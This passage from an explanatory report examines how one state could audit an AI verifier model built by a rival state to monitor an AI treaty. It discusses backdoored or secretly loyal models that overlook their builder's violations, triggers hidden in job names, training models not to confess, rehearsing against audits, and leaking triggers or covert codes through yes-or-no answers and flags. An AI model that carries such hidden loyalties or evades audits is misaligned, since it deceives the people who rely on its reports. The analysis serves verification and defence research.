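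All these calculations assume that B draws its tests at random from the cases the verifier will process in use. That is a reasonable aim for accidental flaws, but it fails for a backdoor because A decides when the trigger appears. A can keep the trigger out of every test and then put it into the name of every job it wants to hide. The bound of 3/*n* then applies only to records without the trigger, however large *n* becomes.

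*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how many tests an auditor who sees only outputs would need to find a trigger. If the trigger occurs in a fraction *ε* of random tests, finding it with probability 1 − *η* takes about ln(1/*η*)/*ε* tests. For a trigger that occurs in one test in a million, a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes about three million tests, which B could perhaps run. If the trigger is one particular string of five tokens and each test contains one random string of that length, B would need about 3 × 10²⁵ tests for the same chance.

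B also cannot count on doing better by choosing each test based on earlier answers. Srivastava considers a backdoored model that answers exactly like a safe one until the trigger appears, so earlier answers do not help the auditor choose the next test. If triggers are scattered at random among the possible inputs, each new test has the same chance *ε* of finding one, whatever the auditor has learned.

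Real backdoors may be less well hidden than the worst case that Srivastava's limits describe. The output of one AuditBench model, for example, included made-up users from the company it had learned to favour, which exposed the bias. B cannot assume that A's engineers would achieve the worst case, but a certificate has to allow for the possibility.

### When defence is possible in theory

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with access to the weights. Their proof leaves open whether a defender could protect against backdoors without certifying the whole model, and two papers from 2024 look for ways to do this.

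In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender checks each input as it arrives. For the verifier, this would mean checking whether each job has set off a backdoor. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, first chooses an honest function. A trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker builds a second function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest function on all except a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

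With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if *ε* is small compared with 1/*V*. Here *V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the functions in the class can, between them, produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender learns several new functions from random examples of the suspect function's behaviour and has them vote on the input. A backdoor that affects very few inputs will probably be missing from the examples, so the vote will disagree with the suspect function on the trigger.

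That procedure can take impossibly long. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. When the inputs are uniformly random, there is also a very fast defence for decision trees of moderate size, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series of questions.

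The paper proves that no fast defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, which covers practically any computation that finishes in a reasonable time. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist, including one that scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The paper leaves open the case of shallow circuits, and none of the fast defences it presents covers a large language model.

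The theorem also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the honest function and the altered one would be interchangeable, and the defender would have no basis for calling either one backdoored. A would choose its own trigger, so even the positive results would give B no guarantee. B might bring the verifier somewhat closer to the theorem's conditions by having the sealed facility replace job names with random labels before the verifier reads them. A would then need a trigger that survives the relabelling, such as the subject of the research.

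Christiano and colleagues are more interested in models that learn deception during training without an attacker. They point out that a defender who can study the whole training process may find a trigger hidden in the finished model. In their construction for circuits, anyone with the secret key used to build the backdoor could easily find the trigger. This gives B another reason to ask for A's training records, though A could leave out whatever corresponds to the key.

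Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, try to remove backdoors without finding them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their example of a threat involves a model very similar to the verifier. A tax authority buys a model that decides which returns a human auditor should examine. The supplier has built it so that a small change in how an address is written, such as "E" for "East", makes the model pass a fraudulent return.

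The remedy builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a scattered 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it is right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this many times with different values of *u*, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* itself wrong.

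Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to learned models by querying them at random points instead of at the input an attacker may have chosen. Their method needs no access to the weights. It assumes only that the model has good average accuracy, which the user can check, and that the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Their theorems cover answers close to a linear function or a polynomial, as well as Fourier-heavy functions, which include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. Even in the linear case, with 1,000 input variables, the basic method keeps the corrected answer within a given margin of error only if the original model's error is usually no more than 1/20,000 of that margin.

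In the running example, adding up chip-hours is a linear calculation, so the theorem could apply to it, but two governments can already check a short program that does this. B needs the verifier to recognise ten unrelated-looking jobs as one training run, and nobody has shown that the correct answers for this task are close to any function the theorem covers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and ask whether wider families of real-world problems would allow the same kind of defence.

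### The audit as a deterrent

The best reply to all this is that the audit only has to make A expect to lose by planting a loyalty, so B does not need proof. By the same reasoning as for violations of the agreement itself, an audit with a 58 per cent detection rate deters A if the gain from a disloyal verifier is less than about 1.4 times the loss from exposure. That limit falls to 0.28 times the loss at a 22 per cent detection rate and rises to 99 times at 99 per cent.

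If the prospect of an audit deters A, B can also start from a lower estimate of the risk. Suppose B lowers its estimate of the chance that A has planted something from 50 to 10 per cent. A clean result from the 58 per cent audit then leaves a chance of 4.5 per cent instead of 30. Most of the improvement comes from A's decision not to try, so an audit that never caught anyone might still have been worth doing. Deterring A would do nothing about accidental flaws, or about a loyalty that a third state had planted without A's knowledge.

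A also has to lose something if the audit exposes a backdoor. Otherwise, A could call the backdoor an accident of training and offer a replacement. If B had to accept that each time, A could keep submitting flawed versions. Each would have a 42 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of five passed would be 93 per cent.

A builder that can rehearse the audit in private can avoid risking exposure by submitting only a version that passes. At a detection rate of 58 per cent, it would need to build between two and three versions on average to get one that passes once. At 99 per cent it would need about 100, which is still feasible if each version takes only a short round of fine-tuning.

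How far this lowers B's real detection rate depends on how strongly misses are correlated between runs. B would still catch 58 per cent if runs were independent, because passing a rehearsal would not change the chance of being caught in the next run, but none if every run gave the same result. For a case in between, suppose that half of A's versions are as easy to catch as the AuditBench models' concern for animals, and the other half are as hard to catch as those models' deference to users. B's audit would catch 60 per cent of all versions. But a version that passed two rehearsals would be of the harder kind 99 per cent of the time, so B would catch only about 27 per cent of the versions that passed both. The largest gain that B could deter would fall from 1.5 times A's loss to less than 0.4 times.

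A can also train a model on the results of its rehearsals. Sheshadri and colleagues did this when they taught their models not to confess. An automated system looked for questions and opening words that drew a confession, another model rewrote the replies to remove it, and the researchers trained on the rewritten replies. The models then confessed far less often when asked questions that had not appeared in the training. A would therefore need only a good idea of the kind of questions B would ask, not the exact questions.

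In the game that Christiano and colleagues describe, the attacker knows the defender's method from the start, so any defence that wins the game also works against an attacker who has rehearsed. Without a comparable defence for language models, B's ability to deter A depends on A being unsure what the audit will include.

A cannot practice against audit methods that do not exist yet. If B could re-examine the same weights years later with better tools, A would have to weigh the risk of being exposed even after the verifier passed its first audit. That risk might deter a government that values its reputation or expects the agreement to last. It would matter less to one that needed a forbidden training run to go unreported only for the 290 days or so that the run might take.

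## Running the audit between two states

B needs A's cooperation to audit the verifier, and A will cooperate only on terms that protect its own secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set three conditions for one country to evaluate another's model. The model tested must be the one in use, neither side's secrets may leak, and the tests must measure what they are meant to. They think that engineers can probably meet the first two conditions, but that developing good tests will take long scientific work.

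### Handing over the model

B wants the weights, the training records and permission to retrain copies, because several of the strongest audit methods need them. According to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, the team that failed in Anthropic's hidden-objective game was the one that could only put questions to the model.

A fears that B will keep a copy of the model. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive an auditor could carry in a pocket. With a copy, B could use the model for its own purposes or strip out its safeguards.

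Researchers in both China and the United States want tests that avoid this. Dong calls on scientists in the two countries, with colleagues from Europe, Singapore and elsewhere, to work out how outsiders can check a model "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, likewise looks for methods that protect models, data and code from theft. The disagreement is over who sets the rules. Dong complains that American institutions write the standards for American products, and that access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. Dong also accepts that a safety pledge without outside verification does little to reassure Washington.

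A could protect the weights and still allow more than black-box tests by loading them into a sealed facility where B's software can read them but B's staff cannot take them away. Harack and colleagues describe a way to protect the model in transit. Hardware in A's data centre encrypts the finished model with one key from each state, and nobody can open it before it reaches the facility. A cannot use the model either until B releases its key, which gives A a reason not to stall.

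This would protect the model from theft, but B could still learn how to fool it. Suppose the facility releases only yes-or-no answers. A thousand of them amount to 125 bytes, a negligible part of a terabyte. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a string of five tokens takes only about 83 bits to specify. If B's auditors found a string that made the verifier overlook violations, they could use 83 yes-or-no answers to send it to B, which could then put it in the names of its own forbidden jobs. A can't simply ban B from taking out such information, because B would need to reveal a trigger to prove that A had planted one.

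A could build the verifier from a public model, so that its theft would matter much less. But then B, and anyone else, could practise fooling a closely related model for as long as they liked.

### Choosing the site

Neither state would want the audit held on the other's territory, because the host controls which people and equipment can enter, can monitor signals coming out, and can seize the building. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre in a third country, which both states inspect and monitor. Nothing would normally enter or leave without both states' consent.

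Each state might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the facility's memory if it feared an attack. State A could abuse this right to end an audit that was going badly, so the agreement would have to say that a verifier fails if its builder wipes the memory before the audit is complete.

Harack and colleagues think construction of such a facility could start immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They call developing one, or discovering that it is infeasible, a major crux for AI verification. Baker and colleagues at RAND also list, among the things still to be built, small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

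Even if the building were perfectly guarded, the states would have to choose between advanced chips that might contain backdoors and older, slower ones that they could check. The slower chips would probably be fast enough for an audit, but they might not be for a verifier that has to keep up with thousands of jobs a month.

### Choosing the tools

A wants to read every program that B runs on the verifier, because B could use tests to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that shows whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. B could similarly test which concealment methods the verifier recognises, and so learn what A knows about B's data centres. But B wants to keep its tests secret so that A cannot train the verifier to pass them.

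Harack and colleagues suggest making the testing infrastructure public and keeping some of the test content private. A could refuse a test that looked likely to expose its secrets. If it refused a plainly harmless one, other governments might conclude that it was hiding something.

Rival states have negotiated over inspection equipment before. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors. The observed country could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself.

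Technicians can measure a camera's resolution, but they have no comparable check for an AI agent that audits other models. If A supplies the auditor, the auditor may share the verifier's loyalty. If B supplies it, A will fear that it will invent faults or leak secrets. Using another AI model to audit the auditor will lead to the same argument about that model.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that the states jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both trust, but they warn that a model capable enough for some of these tasks may not be trustworthy. Harack and colleagues suggest that several parties each develop private tools and compare the results. If the results diverged, the parties would examine the tools more closely and could eventually bring in human assessors.

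Each state could also bring its own auditor. B would trust a report of "no faults found" only if it came from its own auditor, since B could not reproduce such a report. A would have to accept only accusations it could reproduce, for example by entering a suspect job name itself. This would not help a state so far behind in AI that its auditor was too weak to find anything.

### Testing and reporting

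Most of the testing could use confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips. It shields data from whoever operates the machine and lets outsiders verify which code is running. Both states could approve a fixed set of tests and confirm that no other code accessed the verifier.

An auditor who finds an odd result will want to follow it up, perhaps by retraining a copy or looking at a different layer. Approving every such step in advance is hard, so Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors work inside a data centre that both sides trust. A worries that nobody can wipe a human inspector's memory. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which human assessors would send out one bit per judgement, possibly by raising a flag that observers can see from outside the building. The assessors might then have to agree not to work for any state or major AI company for some years. In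 an extreme case they might live in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues think this is unworkable in most situations. Microsoft and Huawei offer milder precedents, as both already let governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms.

Even with good access, the tests may miss a planted flaw. Scher and Thiergart thought the evaluations of 2024 were unlikely to work against a builder trying to defeat them. Harack and colleagues were unsure whether even skilled people with full information could find abilities that a builder had locked behind a password. Later evidence gives these doubts some support. In the British sandbagging game, the blue team had the weights and 240 hours, and still misjudged three of the five models.

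After the tests, B would want to announce a verdict without revealing its methods, while A would want to see the evidence and reply to it. A verdict of "sound" or "flawed" alone would not show how much the auditors had been able to check. A more useful report would list the behaviours they looked for, the access they had, the tests A refused and how often the same methods had found known flaws. It should also allow a verdict of "unresolved", because otherwise auditors who suspect a flaw but cannot prove it would have to either clear the verifier or accuse A.

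### Confirming that the audited model is the one in use

After a successful audit, A could install a different model. The usual safeguard is a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. In practice, changing even one weight changes the hash. A chip can calculate the hash of the model it is running and sign that hash with a secret key built into its hardware. B can then compare the signed hash with the one from the audit.

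This works only if A cannot extract the key or otherwise tamper with the chip. Scher and Thiergart note that NVIDIA did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. Harack and colleagues propose a further check that relies less on the key. B sends the chip a random question that can be answered only by using the right model, and allows about 50 milliseconds for the answer. A chip running a different model would miss the deadline, because loading the right one into memory would take at least several seconds. Nobody has yet designed a suitable question.

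The hash must cover everything that affects the verifier's reports, including its standing instructions and the software that prepares the records. Otherwise, A could keep the audited weights and add an instruction to disregard certain jobs. Updates are another problem, because developers often modify a model after outside testers have examined it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record that shows whether a new version differs from the audited one by only a few changes. But a few changes may be enough to plant a backdoor, so B would want at least a partial audit after every update.

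A matching hash would not make B any more confident in the audit itself, because the hash would still match if the model had a backdoor that the auditors missed.

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible many of these elements were in November 2024, and how long each would take to develop.

| Element | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | High | Under 1 year |
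| International interviews with AI developers' staff | High | Under 1 year |
| A filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs for banned content | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
| A jointly trusted "evaluations bot" | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Security that keeps a model's weights in one data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A model that will not help to break treaties | Medium | 1–100 years |

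They put a question mark after the 100. That last element is demanding for a verifier, which has to report violations as well as refuse to help with them. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies that verification needs. In August 2026 Dong still described verifiable safety as early-stage.

### Watching the verifier being trained

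B could ask to follow the training from the start instead of examining only the finished model. Suppose A saves the weights at 1,000 points during fine-tuning and deposits a hash of each version. B's software, running inside the sealed facility, repeats the training between some of these points and compares the results with the saved weights. If A had secretly added documents to the training between two of these points, repeating it on the recorded data alone would not produce the saved weights.

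If B repeats 50 randomly chosen stretches out of 1,000, it has only a 5 per cent chance of including the one that A tampered with. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to repeat 950. That would be extremely expensive for the months of training behind a general model, though probably affordable for a short fine-tuning. The computation would also have to be reproducible, which would let B recheck some of the verifier's work without trusting the verifier.

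A could evade this check by leaving the poisoned documents in the official record, because the repeated training would then match the original. B would have to spot the documents by reading them, and the AI monitor that searched training data for a secret loyalty probably caught no more than half of the planted examples. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool such re-runs as an open problem.

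Training records would therefore be most useful against outside tampering, which A also wants to find. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from, so that investigators can trace a suspicious document. The records could also show what caused an accidental objective, for example that A's graders had penalised false accusations more than missed violations. They offer less protection against a loyalty that A planted carefully. A would also be reluctant to share them. Harack and colleagues think the code for training a model may be the most sensitive information a state has to declare.

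If the two states trained the verifier together, each would approve the data and code and watch the training. This would make it harder for A to plant a loyalty, but would also give B an opportunity to plant one. Bucknall and colleagues warn that rivals could place backdoors in infrastructure they develop together. A few hundred documents can be enough to create a backdoor, so each state would have to screen everything the other contributed.

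Both states would also have the weights and could practise fooling the verifier in private. They could still accidentally give the verifier an objective that neither wanted, or miss a third state's documents in the public data.

Joint training could also help the weaker state catch up. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Those early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information, but the methods for training a frontier model are much harder to separate from the secrets that make it powerful. Bucknall and colleagues think verification research may still suit cooperation between rivals, so A and B could develop audit tools together even if they were not ready to train a model together.

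### Surprising the builder

Secret tests would help B most if A has planted a loyalty in the verifier and trained it to pass the known tests. To keep the audit fair, A could deposit a hash of the verifier before learning anything about B's secret tests, and B could deposit a hash of those tests before seeing the verifier. A could not then alter the verifier to pass the tests, and B could not add a test designed to produce a particular embarrassing answer.

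A would still want to inspect the tests before they ran, and it could then prepare its next model to pass them. B would therefore need new methods for each audit. Keeping the tests secret would not make accidental flaws easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide them.

A red team could measure how well B's methods work. B's specialists would plant different loyalties in copies of the verifier inside the sealed facility. B's auditors would then try to find those loyalties without knowing which copies the specialists had changed. This would give a detection rate for models of the verifier's size and purpose, which existing tests lack. It would not give a reliable false positive rate, because the unchanged copies might contain a loyalty that A had planted. The detection rate might also overstate B's chance of finding A's loyalty if A knew better ways to hide one than B's specialists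 did.

The American researchers Banerjee and Aarne have proposed something similar for domestic use. The US government would organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models, while intelligence teams test the infrastructure that protects those models. Rival states would find such an exercise harder to accept, because A would be giving B's specialists a place to practise corrupting A's model.

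B could also offer a bounty to anyone who finds an input that makes the verifier overlook a clear violation. Outsiders might discover accidental weaknesses by trying unusual records, but they would be less likely to find a long or arbitrary trigger. They would need access to the model, and a government that wanted to cheat might pay them more for a weakness than B would.

### Whom the auditors work for

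The Foundation for American Innovation raises a similar problem within one country. It argues that every American institution now able to evaluate frontier models is in the executive branch. These agencies have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign power, but not whether it favours the executive itself. The executive also buys the developers' products, decides on export licences for chips and enforces competition law, so a company might adapt its models to the government's wishes without being ordered to. The access that lets officials test a model for loyalties could also let them influence its behaviour.

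The commentary argues from incentives and cites no case of an executive branch planting a loyalty. It proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. It also suggests that developers might welcome one. If an official pressed a company to insert a backdoor and the evaluator's tests were good enough, the company could truthfully reply that the evaluator would find it.

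A's security agencies would have little reason to search the verifier for a loyalty to A. B's auditors would search hard for one, but not for a loyalty to B. Two teams with opposite interests might therefore check for most of the loyalties that either state could plant.

Auditors from A and B would be less reliable about reporting weaknesses that either state could use. Suppose B's auditors discover that the verifier clears any job with "calibration" in its name. Reporting this would lead A to repair the verifier, so they might keep quiet to let B hide its own forbidden runs. A's engineers might also find the weakness and keep quiet, and the verifier would then receive a certificate that neither government believed. Harack and colleagues suggest giving assessors from neutral states more access to private code and data. These assessors would have less reason to keep a weakness secret, though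 their governments might depend on A or B for chips or military protection.

The engineers who planted a loyalty are the people most likely to know about it. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart recommend both too, and suggest that states guarantee asylum to whistleblowers. If ten people knew about a loyalty and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would reveal it is about 40 per cent. A could lower that chance by telling fewer people or choosing more loyal ones. Engineers could not reveal an accidental objective or outside tampering that they had not noticed, although an interviewer might learn about careless training.

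### One verifier from each side

B could avoid relying on A's model by supplying its own verifier. Both models would read both states' records inside the neutral data centre, and people would examine any job on which the models disagreed.

Suppose B's verifier catches 95 per cent of A's violations and B trusts it completely. Even if A's verifier is disloyal, the two together catch at least 95 per cent. That deters A as long as its gain from cheating is less than 19 times its loss from being caught. With A's verifier alone, B would get the same protection only if it were certain that the verifier was sound. If both verifiers were sound and their misses were independent, only 0.25 per cent of violations would escape both. Harack and colleagues multiply miss rates in the same way for any pair of independent checks.

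This protects well against a loyalty planted by either builder, but less well against accidental flaws and outside tampering, because two models trained on much of the same public text may share a blind spot or take in the same poisoned documents. It also requires B to have a good model. If B's verifier detected only 40 per cent of A's violations, and A's verifier concealed all of them, A would profit from cheating whenever the gain from an undetected violation was more than about two thirds of the loss from being caught.

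A would also have new fears, because a model built by its rival would be reading its secrets. B's verifier might flag A's most sensitive jobs just to make people look at them. It could also use its flags as a code. Picking one job out of 10,000 conveys about 13 bits, so seven flags could carry the 83 bits needed for a five-token string. To limit both risks, the facility could keep the identity of a flagged job from B while neutral assessors examined it, and the agreement could cap the number of flags each month. A low cap would also limit how many real violations B could pursue.

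Even two sound verifiers would sometimes flag legitimate jobs, which the assessors would then have to check. If each verifier wrongly flagged one legitimate job in 10,000, and A ran 10,000 jobs a month, the assessors would have to open the files on about two legitimate jobs a month from A alone.

### A model that only points to evidence

The states could also limit the verifier to directing inspectors to particular logs, code or messages. The inspectors would then decide whether these showed a violation. The clearest benefit is protection against false accusations, since the inspectors could dismiss a mistaken or malicious flag after reading the evidence. B also would not have to accept how A's model interpreted the agreement. Where a claim was precise enough, the model could attach a certificate that a simple program could check.

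Scher and Thiergart describe a similar filter. One country writes a program that checks what goes into and comes out of the other country's AI models. The program reports only whether each item is permitted, and a multinational committee, working without outside connections, examines the items it rejects. They think such a filter could miss many individual violations and still be useful, because a country that cheated seriously would need many queries and would be in trouble if the filter caught even one. This argument holds for accidental misses but not for a disloyal verifier, which would overlook every violation by its builder that it recognised.

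Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control because certainty about a model's integrity may never be possible. Control means monitoring the model in use and blocking harmful behaviour. It works well when a model tries to do something forbidden, such as deleting a log. But if the verifier fails to report a job, there is no action to block.

Inspectors would therefore have to examine some jobs that the verifier had not flagged. Suppose A hides ten parts of a forbidden run among 10,000 jobs, and an inspector who sees one part has a 30 per cent chance of recognising it. If the inspectors read a random 1 per cent of the jobs, they have about a 3 per cent chance of finding the run. They would need to read about 2,200 jobs to have an even chance.

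The inspectors could improve the odds by concentrating on large jobs. The cluster in the running example needs about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so it could finish only about a dozen jobs of that size in a year, and the inspectors could read the records of every one. To stay below that size, A would have to split a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations into more than thirty jobs. The inspectors would then have to search the smaller jobs again, and would need the verifier to select which ones to check.
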